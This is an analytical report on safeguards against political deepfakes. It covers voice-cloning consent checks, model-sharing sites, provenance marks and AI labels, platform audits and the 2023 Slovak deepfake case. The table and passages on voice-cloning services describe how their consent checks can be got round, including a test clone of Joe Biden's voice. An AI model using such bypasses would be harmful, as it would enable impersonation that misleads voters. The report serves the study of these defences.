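Jadoun said his team refused all such requests. Hardly any automatic safeguard would have caught them. A consent check would have approved the job because the client was offering his own face, and a block on deceptive claims about opponents would not have applied because the video involved no opponent. Only someone who heard the reason for the request could tell that the video was meant to create a liar's dividend.

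The evidence for these refusals comes from Jadoun himself, and his business depends on a reputation for responsibility. His record is also mixed. Outlook India's *Deepfakes Take Center Stage In India's Elections* (2024) reports that his studio made a video in which Y.S. Rajasekhara Reddy, a dead politician, endorsed his son Jagan Mohan Reddy, then chief minister of Andhra Pradesh. No official account posted the video, but it went viral on WhatsApp. BOOM's *Once A Student Politician, This Man Is Teaching How To Make Deepfakes* reports that Jadoun also teaches people to make deepfakes.

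Refusals at this layer were also voluntary. Jadoun told The Christian Science Monitor that there were no guidelines on deepfakes (*Could TikTok hoaxes tip upcoming South Asian elections?*), and he told Index on Censorship that he was not sure other agencies had similar filters. Indian parties may have spent up to $50 million on AI-generated content that year, so a client he turned away would have had other studios to call. Each call would reveal what the politician was hiding to another outsider, which may deter some clients, but nobody has counted how many gave up.

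### Proving that a voice is yours

Voice-cloning services have no such conversation with their customers, so they have to build a check into the software. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami gives the details for each service, and the table compares the results with two stricter checks that companies described in 2026.

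| Check | Services | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Tick a box saying the speaker agreed | ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo (2025) | Tick the box |
| Record the voice live | Resemble AI (2025) | Play a recording from a computer, as the testers did |
| Record a set consent statement | Descript (2025) | Have another service's clone speak it |
| Read a script live, which software compares with the voice sample | ElevenLabs; Alania-2, for professional clones (2026) | Have another clone read the script |

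The last check is the strongest because the script is new each time, so a recording of an old speech will not contain the right words. Someone with a clone made elsewhere could still pass, and open-weight models can produce one in seconds. But a person with a clone good enough to pass has much less need of the service.

A live check protects everyone, including the volunteer coordinator or county clerk whom no company would think to put on a list. It also blocks some legitimate uses. A candidate who has already lost his voice to laryngitis could not read the script, and a party could not clone a dead founder's voice even with his heirs' consent.

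ElevenLabs also screens uploaded samples against No-Go Voices, its list of public officials, candidates and celebrities. The company told Consumer Reports in 2025 that the list blocked hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update. A list of that size would miss most candidates. In *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), ElevenLabs says it keeps expanding the list, including when new election cycles begin, and can trace a recording to the account that made it. These are the company's own descriptions, and it gives no figures for how often the measures work.

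More recent outside tests of Speechify found weak safeguards. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, reports that opening an account took only an email address. The software asked users to read a script aloud but accepted a recording of something else. Users could also skip the script by uploading a file and ticking a box. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from one of his speeches and had it repeat the message of the 2024 New Hampshire robocalls word for word. Speechify's terms prohibit deceptive clones made without the speaker's consent.

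The complaint is an advocacy document, and its legal claims remain untested. But its tests are simple enough for anyone to repeat, and they agree with the Consumer Reports result from sixteen months earlier. The company had read about the best-known voice fake in American politics and had received questions from Consumer Reports about its safeguards. It was still selling voice cloning that could reproduce the fake, as part of a plan advertised at $19 a month.

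Newer services start with some of the same gaps. *Alania-2* (2026), a technical report on a Turkish speech system, describes them more openly than most. Customers who order a high-quality "professional" clone must pass the live check, but for an "instant" clone the company relies on the user's word. It has no specific policy on public figures beyond requiring consent and does not yet watermark its audio. An instant clone may well be good enough for a fake phone call, since a phone line hides many flaws.

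### Sites that share models

Base image models can often draw a president without any add-on, because their training data includes many photographs of presidents. For a less famous face, people use an adapter, a small add-on file that teaches the model one person's appearance. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, report that making one takes as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a powerful home computer. They counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular model-sharing site. Those models had almost 15 million downloads in total.

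Politicians hardly featured among the 100 most downloaded adapters. Of these, 46 depicted people who work in film or television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in adult content and 13 internet personalities. The other two covered mixed groups. In a wider sample of Civitai and Hugging Face models, 96% of the people depicted were women, and many models seemed intended for making sexual images without consent. Such images do serious harm, and women in politics can be targets too, but the download figures suggest that people who wanted election fakes were not mainly looking for adapters. The figures do not rule out rarely downloaded models of local candidates, and someone could make one in fifteen minutes without ever uploading it to a site.

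The sites' rules had little effect until money was involved. Hugging Face prohibited publishing content without the consent of the people shown, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models of real people on the site, none of whose descriptions mentioned consent. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but allowed the models that could make them. In May 2025, it announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, including public figures. Civitai said in its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), that it had to do this to continue talks with specialist payment partners. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company also cited new laws.

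Users anticipated the change and organised on the chat service Discord to save the models. They then uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is equal to about one-seventh of the 34,439 models Hawkins and colleagues had counted. This figure is only a rough guide to substitution, because people probably saved the most popular models first and because it leaves out other sites and copies already on users' computers.

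Removal did make the models harder to find. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) quotes users who preferred Civitai because there, unlike on Hugging Face, they could see at a glance what each model produced. Many of Civitai's users moved to another site, Tensor.Art, which then announced that it was also "temporarily" restricting models of real celebrities. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* attributes that decision, like Civitai's, to payment processors. They had pushed both sites into bans within a few months because of pornography, not politics. A site that takes no card payments would not face the same pressure.

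## Provenance marks and AI labels

Refusals and consent checks are meant to prevent a clip from being made. Provenance marks instead help people recognise AI-generated clips after they are made, on services that the developer doesn't run. A voter benefits only if the mark survives the upload, the platform reads it, and the platform shows an AI label that the voter understands.

### From generator to feed

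When someone asks a commercial image generator for a photorealistic picture of a Senate candidate taking an envelope of cash, the generator can attach a signed record to the file, naming the tool that made the picture and sometimes the author and later edits. The signature lets software detect whether anyone has altered the record. The C2PA standard works this way, and companies call its records Content Credentials. Other tools write simpler metadata. Meta AI fills in a standard field for the type of source, according to *AI disclosure on social media* by IPTC, the press standards body that maintains the field.

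The generator can also put an invisible watermark in the picture itself by changing the pixels in a pattern that people can't see but matching software can find. One example is Google's SynthID, which EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union site, describes among other detection tools.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that a screenshot removes signed metadata, and platforms that don't support the standard may remove it too. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture, but a platform needs the right software to read it. Neither method helps if the maker runs an open-weight model at home and leaves out the marking step.

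When the maker uploads the picture, the platform's software can check the file for marks it recognises. The platform usually then stores its own processed copy, which may no longer contain the metadata. If the software found a mark, the platform can add a label. TikTok and X show all their AI labels directly on the post, but Instagram and YouTube put some only in the description, which takes one or two taps to open.

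That is a platform-applied label. With a creator-applied label, the uploader declares the use of AI and the platform displays the declaration. TikTok words the two differently, so viewers can tell who made the claim. Instagram requires creators to label photorealistic video and realistic audio but not still images, so the person with the cash picture would break no labelling rule. X lets creators add a label but doesn't require it. Someone who wants voters to believe the picture has a strong reason to skip the label anyway, so creator labels mostly identify people who were willing to be open about using AI. Even an honest label doesn't convince everyone, since some Indonesians believed Golkar's Suharto video despite its AI notice.

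An AI label shows only how an item was made, whereas a fact-check assesses whether a claim is true. If someone posted a genuine photograph of a 2015 flood as a picture of a flood yesterday, it would get no AI label, though a fact-checker would call the post false. If a newspaper illustrated an accurate story with an AI picture, the picture would get a label.

### Detecting fakes without a mark

If a picture has no mark, a platform can still run a detector, a program trained to find the traces that generators leave. In 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues saw no clear evidence that platforms did this. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026 without publishing details of how it works.

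Detectors have a base-rate problem. Suppose 1% of 10,000 posts contain AI-generated media, and a detector catches 90% of the generated posts (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the real ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 585 posts, but only 90 of them (15%) contain AI-generated media. Because there are 99 real posts for each generated one, a small error rate on real posts produces more flags than a high success rate on generated posts. If a quarter of the posts were generated, about 86% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

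Better detectors help less than one might expect. AI or Not advertises 98.9% accuracy. If that figure held equally for real and generated images, and 1% of posts were generated, the detector would flag about 99 fakes and 109 real posts in every 10,000, so more than half of the posts it flagged would be real. NewsGuard found in 2026 that detection tools made mistakes on images from the Iran war. AI or Not's chief executive told NewsGuard that low image quality can sometimes affect the result. People often forward low-quality copies of war footage and candidates' gaffes.

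Wrong labels are particularly harmful in politics, because a platform's own AI label on a genuine video would add to the liar's dividend. YouTube lets creators remove labels that come from its internal detector, but not labels based on more reliable signals such as metadata. This is a reasonable protection for people who post real footage, but someone who uploads an unmarked deepfake can presumably remove its label too. Platforms that rely on marks rarely mislabel genuine recordings, which are unlikely to carry a signed record from an AI generator, but they miss many fakes.

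### Testing four platforms in 2026

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this chain works by auditing Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, first with the researchers' own uploads and then with other people's posts.

In a test on 21 September 2026, ten popular AI tools were asked for a hyperrealistic picture and video of a person walking down the street. Not every tool made both, so the test produced 17 files. Fifteen had a machine-readable mark, and the other two, from the company Luma, had only a visible watermark. All 17 were uploaded to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos were also uploaded to YouTube. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Among files with a machine-readable mark, they had labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%).

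All four platforms labelled every file they received from Google's Gemini. Instagram and X labelled both of OpenAI's files. TikTok labelled neither and YouTube missed the video, even though the files had C2PA metadata, which both platforms say they use. X labelled nothing from Meta AI, Adobe or CapCut, a video editor from TikTok's owner, although these generators had also marked their files.

The researchers also downloaded the posts to check whether the marks had survived. Most were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still find. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a new mark to match its label. So when someone saves a labelled clip from a platform other than TikTok and posts it elsewhere, the file will often have no metadata, and the second platform has to recognise a watermark or guess whether the clip is AI-generated.

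The other half of the audit used 10,722 public posts, which the researchers collected at the end of August by searching for 20 keywords on each platform. Fifteen of the keywords, such as "war", "migrants", "trump" and "politician", related to risks listed in EU law. The other five, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", were about AI. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, working mostly in pairs and settling disagreements by discussion. They judged 177 posts to be generated or manipulated, and 75 of those to be deepfakes as EU law defines them.

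Of the 400 posts in this sample that came from the risk keywords, 43 were deepfakes. Only 14 of these (33%) had an AI label from the platform's own labelling system. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The audit's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the count includes labels that creators had switched on, so the platforms' own detection probably found fewer than 14. In the full collection, creators had applied roughly 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms where the researchers could distinguish creators' labels from the platforms' own.

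Not all of these 43 posts were political misuse, because the EU's definition covers realistic fakes of anything that could plausibly exist, such as an invented storm in an unnamed town. The researchers found fabricated war footage and many AI depictions of politicians, but didn't report a separate labelling rate for those. They judged posts by their visuals, using sound only as supporting evidence, so the audit shows little about cloned voices.

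Labels were much more common on posts that the researchers had found through AI keywords. Creators who tag a video "madewithai" aren't hiding its origin, so they may be more likely to add a label and less likely to strip the marks. If so, the system works less well on deceptive posts, and the overall labelling rate overstates how much it protects voters from them.

The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views and an average of eight million, so a few drew very large audiences. These figures include labelled deepfakes and some from the AI keywords. They also come from posts that platforms recommended to new accounts, which are likely to be popular already. In the 2025 Canadian election study, by contrast, most AI images on X got hardly any attention. The audit therefore doesn't show how many people a typical fake reaches, but it shows that platforms recommend unlabelled deepfakes.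 Two to four weeks later, only four of the deepfakes had disappeared.

The researchers coded an item as generated only when they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had classed as unclear or not generated had an AI label. Either the platform had detected an invisible mark, or it had labelled real footage by mistake. Outsiders can't tell which from public data. The EU requires platforms to file their moderation decisions in a public database, but the database has no filter for labels.

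### Better than a year earlier

Rijsbosch and colleagues describe a June 2025 audit of Instagram and TikTok by the nonprofit AI Forensics. About a quarter of the top search results for common hashtags unrelated to AI contained AI-generated material. Even counting AI hashtags in captions as labels, only about half of this material on TikTok and under a quarter on Instagram was labelled. Creators had added most of the labels. That August, AI Forensics examined TikTok accounts that use AI agents to mass-produce videos. Creators had labelled 30% of the posts and mentioned AI in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%.

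Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran the first large upload test in October 2025. It posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169, or 33%. TikTok labelled only content made with its own in-app tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with theirs. In a Washington Post test recorded in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the Content Credentials on the newspaper's fake video, and only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

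Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March 2026 repeat of its September test, using more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The September test used fewer files but more generators.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
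| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

The tests are not directly comparable because they used different mixes of generators, which can change the score. Counting only the September files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, Instagram labelled all five, TikTok three of five and YouTube one of two. Instagram's improvement is too large to be explained by the sample, but the evidence that TikTok improved is weaker, and YouTube may not have improved at all. Indicator also found that results depended on the upload device, which the September test did not vary.

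Some of the March failures came from mismatched standards. Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, and IPTC infers that the other platforms weren't checking the field that Meta AI fills in. By September, TikTok was labelling a Meta AI picture. Such mismatches are easy to fix, and a platform that fixes them will catch more careless fakes, but people can still avoid detection by taking a screenshot first.

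### Who has to mark and who has to label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on their output. It has also required people and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake to visibly disclose it, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. The Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, which could cover a large share of the people who post deepfakes on social media.

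Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The August and September audit therefore fell within a grace period and can't show whether the law works. A provider that now fails to do so risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice or use other measures, but they should be able to explain how those measures comply.

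The AI Act covers making a deepfake, while the Digital Services Act covers spreading it and requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks, including risks to elections. Article 35(1)(k) lists "prominent markings" on realistic fakes as one measure platforms could take. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend labels and ask platforms to keep them when users share a post again. Labelling is therefore officially expected but not strictly required. The article's wording isn't limited to AI, so it can also cover a convincing fake made in Photoshop.

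California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) reports that State Senator Josh Becker, who co-authored the law, said California and the EU had coordinated the date. The law requires AI providers to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, where technically feasible, identifying the provider, the system and the time of creation. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a three-step plan to mark generated content, then mark much of the real content, and display both marks online. Legislators added duties for large platforms and camera makers in 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025), but those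 duties had not begun when the law took effect.

Legislators amended the Act within weeks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that an amendment of 30 September extended the Act to providers with fewer than a million monthly users. The amendment also requires the hidden mark to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but drops the duty to offer users a visible one. Google had already stopped putting a visible watermark on Gemini's images.

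The amendment also affects open-weight models. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed a model so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the model or stop using it. The provider doesn't have to look for such changes, and it will seldom learn of them when anyone can download the model.

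Providers must also offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made or altered a file. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes an August review of 13 large providers by Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Only one of the existing tools recognised every image from its own company's generator.

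People often ask a chatbot whether an image is AI-generated instead of using a provider's checker. The Brennan Center repeated its test of chatbots after California's law took effect, and they still failed to spot AI-generated images. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, explains that most didn't look for the marks the law requires. They may still comply with the law, which lets a provider put its checker on a separate web page and requires it to cover only that provider's own output. But a voter who asks a chatbot about a suspicious picture of a ballot box can get a confident wrong answer even when the file contains a valid mark.

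India, South Korea and Vietnam have also adopted or prepared labelling rules. Advertisers have a separate duty to put disclaimers on campaign ads.

### What a label does to belief

Better labelling would reduce misuse only if labels stopped people from believing false claims. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this in April 2025 with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each person saw 24 posts in the style of social media, 12 with AI-generated pictures and 12 with human-made ones. Half the claims in each set were true and half were false. One group saw no labels, and another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. A third group saw deliberately flawed labelling, with labels missing from a third of the AI pictures and wrongly added to a third of the human-made ones. People said whether they believed the claim in each post.

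Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI pictures, but they also reduced belief in true claims with AI pictures and increased belief in false claims with human-made pictures. These results fit the possibility that people treat a label as a sign that a claim is false and its absence as a sign that it is true. The researchers had also considered the opposite effect, that labels might remind people that posts can mislead and so make them more careful about everything.

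The experiment measured people's ability to tell true claims from false ones separately from their general tendency to believe or doubt. The measure of ability was *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of true claims a person believes, *F* is the share of false claims they believe, and *z* converts each share to a position on the normal curve. In a hypothetical case where people believe 70% of true claims and 50% of false ones when AI pictures have no labels, *d′* is 0.52. If labels lower both shares by ten points, to 60% and 40%, *d′* is 0.51. People would believe fewer false claims but would be no better at telling them from true ones.

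The increased belief in false claims with human-made pictures matters most for elections, because it would help cheapfakes. If labels make unlabelled items look more trustworthy, a person who switches from AI to an old photograph avoids the label and may also gain credibility. The finding resembles the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the others seem more believable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that the effect persists even when experimenters explain the labelling policy to participants. It also describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, in which calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing, and social media feeds also mix human and AI content.

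The size of these effects on a real platform is uncertain. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants to identify false claims, and told the two labelled groups that a system labelled images that might be AI-generated. People scrolling quickly may ignore a label. The posts also avoided clearly partisan claims, and a voter who dislikes a candidate may need less evidence to believe a damaging picture.

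Labels on text seem to have little effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read messages about four policy proposals, with different labels for who had written them. Of those who saw an AI or human label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their attitudes to the policies, their judgement of the messages' accuracy or their intention to share them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), by contrast, found that a label made content seem less accurate, but had limited effects beyond that.

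That is less surprising for a policy argument than it would be for a fake video. The quality of an argument for a tax cut doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a video of a candidate taking cash is evidence only if a camera recorded it, so a label ought to matter much more for the video. However, Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clark and Lewandowsky on the "continued influence" of deepfake videos despite warnings. People can apparently accept that a video is fake and still think somewhat worse of the person in it.

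The effect of labels on sharing is less clear. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) distinguishes labels that describe how an item was made from labels that warn it may mislead, and reviews evidence that labelling a post did not significantly change how much people said they would engage with it. Some other studies have found that labels reduce engagement. If they do, creators who disclose their use of AI lose views, which gives them a reason not to label their work.

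Even optimistic assumptions suggest a modest benefit. Suppose that all deceptive fakes pass through public platforms, that the platforms label a third of them, and that a label prevents half of the false beliefs an item would have caused. Labelling would then prevent about 17% of the false beliefs. The reduction would be smaller after subtracting people who come to believe an unlabelled cheapfake, and smaller still if makers of fakes learn to strip the marks.

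Training people to examine pictures may avoid some of these side effects. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) gave 1,200 Americans one of five short lessons or none. The lessons ranged from a written list of common errors in AI images to a game, and the best improved people's ability to identify deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without making them more suspicious of real images. Earlier lessons by other researchers had increased that suspicion. The skill may go out of date, since visible errors become rarer as generators improve. Even the Maastricht and St. Gallen researchers spent a long time on some posts without reaching an answer.

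A label that warns of harm may discourage sharing better than one that only mentions AI, because it addresses whether the post is misleading. But software can't determine whether a post is misleading by reading a provenance mark, since the same AI picture may illustrate a true story or a false one. Someone has to check the claim, which takes longer than reading metadata and may not be possible before the polls close.

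## Removal, demotion and correction on public platforms

A public platform that finds a misleading political post can remove it, demote it or correct it. To remove a post, the platform deletes it or blocks it in one country, and may also suspend the account. To demote a post, the platform ranks it lower so that fewer people see it. To correct a post, the platform leaves it up and adds information about whether its claim is true, such as a fact-checker's verdict or a note by other users.

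Platforms usually apply their strictest standard to removal, since a mistake hides a genuine post from everyone. Demotion is easier to justify, but it is harder to contest because users seldom learn about it.

### Harm, deception and coordination

Few platform rules forbid a post just because AI made it. Meta removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with the functioning of political processes, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026). A fake announcement that gives the wrong polling day clearly meets the second test. A fake recording of a candidate admitting to bribery probably does not, because people who hear it can still vote.

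Meta removes "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults but does not apply this rule to adult public figures, according to its *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). The exception protects satire, but it also leaves candidates and the other people whom political deepfakes most often depict with less protection.

A ban on AI itself would remove many harmless images, along with genuine ones that detectors misjudge, and leave cheapfakes untouched.

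Platforms also act against coordinated groups of accounts that hide who runs them and push a shared message. These rules can apply even when every post is harmless on its own, as with the floods of reworded messages in Taiwan. As evidence, staff look at when the accounts were created, how they log in and how quickly they repost one another. The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up to review its decisions on individual posts, considered this kind of enforcement in a ruling on an AI video from an armed conflict. Meta had missed clear signs of engagement abuse by the page that posted the video, and investigated the accounts behind it only after the Board asked. The Board thought that enforcing the rules on behaviour could have prevented the harm, and that measures aimed at single posts often fail.

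### Ads and the test in India

An ordinary post goes live at once, and a person or program reviews it later if users report it or software flags it. An ad is paid for, needs approval before it runs, and must meet extra rules. A platform can therefore treat the same item differently as a post and as an ad. BOOM's *Oversight Board Slams Meta For Letting Celebrity Deepfakes Slip Through* describes a deepfake of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário endorsing an online game he had nothing to do with. Meta removed the ad under its rules on business practices but left the ordinary post up until the case reached the Oversight Board.

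Ad review should be a platform's most effective check, since a rejected ad reaches nobody, but in May 2024, while India was voting, Meta approved 14 of 22 inflammatory ads submitted as a test by the campaign groups Ekō and India Civil Watch International. The ads used AI-made images and were in English and several Indian languages. Some called for violence against Muslims, and one demanded the execution of an opposition leader who, it falsely claimed, wanted to erase Hindus from India. The groups withdrew the ads before any could run.

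The reviewers had as much time as they needed and the worst material was in plain text, so the approvals had little to do with the difficulty of spotting AI. The sample of 22 ads was small, campaigners wrote them to be provocative, and Meta might have caught some after they went live. Even so, the test shows that a company can have complete control of a channel and still recognise only a minority of what it should stop. Advertising is also a narrow channel, because people who want to deceive voters can post for free, which is how the best-known election deepfake spread.

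### Slovakia, hour by hour

Two days before Slovakia's election on Saturday 30 September 2023, a recording began to circulate of a conversation that never took place. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with Monika Tódová, a well-known investigative journalist. The recording lasted two minutes and 13 seconds and covered buying Roma votes, manipulating the count and bribing journalists, according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023).

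The table combines The Dial's account with the timeline in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023), reconstructed from posts, file data and interviews.

| Time on 28 September | Event |
|---|---|
| After 10:00 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwards it to his Telegram channel from a private account called "Gabika Ha" |
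| About 15:00 | Peter Marček, a former MP, posts it on his two personal Facebook accounts |
| About 15:00 | Slovakia's media regulator asks the platforms to block the clip or label it as fake |
| 15:45 | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP start work |
| About 16:00 | The police warn on Facebook about AI fakes in general |
| Shortly before 22:00 | AFP publishes its finding, and Facebook marks posts of the clip as false |
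| Late evening | Meta begins blocking posts |

The time of the regulator's request is approximate. TikTok was the first platform to act on the request, that afternoon. The two accounts also differ on the timing of a statement by Russia's foreign intelligence service, which accused the United States of manipulating the election in Progressive Slovakia's favour. Kőváry Sólymos found it on a Russian news agency's site at 11:43, before the clip appeared on Telegram, while The Dial reports that it came two hours after the clip. Slovak officials noticed the resemblance between the statement and the clip but could not prove a connection.

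Robert Barca, the AFP fact-checker, estimated that the clip had over 100,000 views on Facebook and another 30,000 from one Instagram post. Marček's posts accounted for about 50,000 of the Facebook views, and Harabin's Telegram post drew 13,000. These figures exclude closed groups and the chain emails that carried the recording with a transcript. The clip was hard to track even on Facebook, because it spread mainly through personal accounts. A search tool that covered pages, public groups and verified profiles found only about 20 related posts. Barca learned of Marček's posts from other experts, not from Meta.

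Šimečka called the recording "colossal, blatant stupidity", and Tódová's editor said it was a deepfake. But Slovak law bans campaigning for 48 hours before an election, and according to The Dial, this kept the media and the government from making specific statements about the recording. The police could not say which recording they were warning people about.

### Which safeguard failed

Critics have put much of the blame on Meta's manipulated-media rule. In 2023 it covered only video in which AI made people appear to say words they had never said, so it did not cover fake audio on its own. The Slovak clip's audio was fake, but it circulated as a video file with subtitles and a still picture of the two speakers. Whether the rule applied depended on whether that file counted as a manipulated video.

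The gap probably made little difference that day, because AFP could rate the clip as false whatever its format, and Meta did start blocking posts. The delay did more damage. If Marček's posts followed the pattern of a typical Facebook page post, which gets half its engagement in three hours, about 80% of their engagement was still to come when the police issued their warning, and only about 20% when AFP published. Personal accounts may behave differently, but the police warning came early enough to be useful and was too vague to help. Of the safeguards that failed, the silence law would have been the easiest to fix, by letting election authorities name and deny a specific forgery.

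A clear police statement would have reached newsrooms, moderators and undecided voters six hours sooner. It might not have convinced the people most inclined to believe the clip, and some of them would have taken it as proof of the plot.

Removal was also inconsistent. Meta blocked some posts, but Marček's was still up in November, more than a month after the vote, with only a fact-check attached. The clip also stayed on Telegram, which had refused to sign the EU's voluntary code on disinformation.

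The Oversight Board criticised Meta's rule four months later in a case about an edited video of Joe Biden and his granddaughter. AllSides' *Oversight Board orders Meta to label AI-edited videos of politicians* (2024) reports that the Board let the video stay up because it did not show Biden saying or doing anything he hadn't, but called the policy "incoherent". In April 2024 Meta announced a broader rule that also covered audio and images, and said it would label manipulated media instead of removing it, unless a post broke some other rule. The Slovak clip would fall within the new rule, but Meta would not remove it on that basis.

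### Did the clip decide the election?

Robert Fico, who had campaigned to end military aid to Ukraine, beat Šimečka, and several newspapers asked whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time. The Dial states in a subheading that it did, but concedes in the article that nobody can measure the effect.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue against the suspicion that the clip changed the result. That suspicion rests largely on Šimečka's lead in the exit polls, but Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and were less willing to answer them. Exit polls also question people after they have voted, so they would already reflect any votes the clip had changed, and the clip cannot explain a gap between the exit polls and the result.

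They also argue that Fico's win had older and larger causes. Pro-Kremlin sites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010. Support for Ukraine was fading, and 69% of Slovaks thought refugees got preferential treatment. Only 18% trusted their government, and more than half believed stories about election manipulation before anyone heard the recording. The clip therefore mostly repeated what its audience already thought.

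The size of the result suggests that the clip did not decide the election. Fico's party won by about five percentage points, or nearly 150,000 votes. The clip's known views on Facebook, Instagram and Telegram come to about 143,000, and many of those were repeat viewings or came from people who disbelieved it or had already chosen how to vote. Emails and private groups could have added many more views, but the clip would still have had to change an implausible number of minds to affect the outcome.

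The same evidence can also support a more worried conclusion, which De Nadal and Jančárik partly accept. Low trust made Slovakia vulnerable to misinformation, and studies that find little misinformation often cover countries where people trust the news more. De Nadal and Jančárik also worry about politicians who share a fake and claim to believe it. Marček and Harabin gave the clip an audience that an anonymous Telegram account lacked, though Harabin later said he didn't remember sharing it. A rule that judges only the clip doesn't address their role in spreading it.

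### Too early for a label

A later case shows how Meta's revised rules work in practice. Someone altered a protest video so that it appeared to show support for Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president. Meta's software flagged the video and lowered its visibility outside the United States, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. The video was queued for fact-checking, but the fact-checkers had too many posts and never got to it. About 100,000 people saw it. Meta's Oversight Board agreed that the video could stay up, but said Meta should have given it a "High-Risk" label.

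The Oversight Board never ruled on an apparently AI-generated video of Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader. A Facebook page about politics posted the eight-second video, in which he appeared to rage about campaign robocalls, on 4 November 2025. It drew over 100,000 views. According to the Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026), 209 users reported it within 20 days. Meta sent one of those reports for review, an automated system found no violation, and no fact-checker rated the video. The Board announced the case on 23 April 2026, eleven days after Magyar's party won the election, and dropped it on 12 May because the user had deleted the post.

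Meta had told the Board that the video would not have qualified for even an AI label, because it seemed meant as comedy and because the user had posted it "well in advance of a critical event", the April election. The first reason is fair, since nearly half of the video's 3,000 reactions were laughing ones. The second is a bad reason because it rules out a label five months before the vote, when Meta has plenty of time to review a fake, and reserves Meta's attention for the final days, when seven hours can be too long. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organisations, told the Board that Meta should label anything with a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public.

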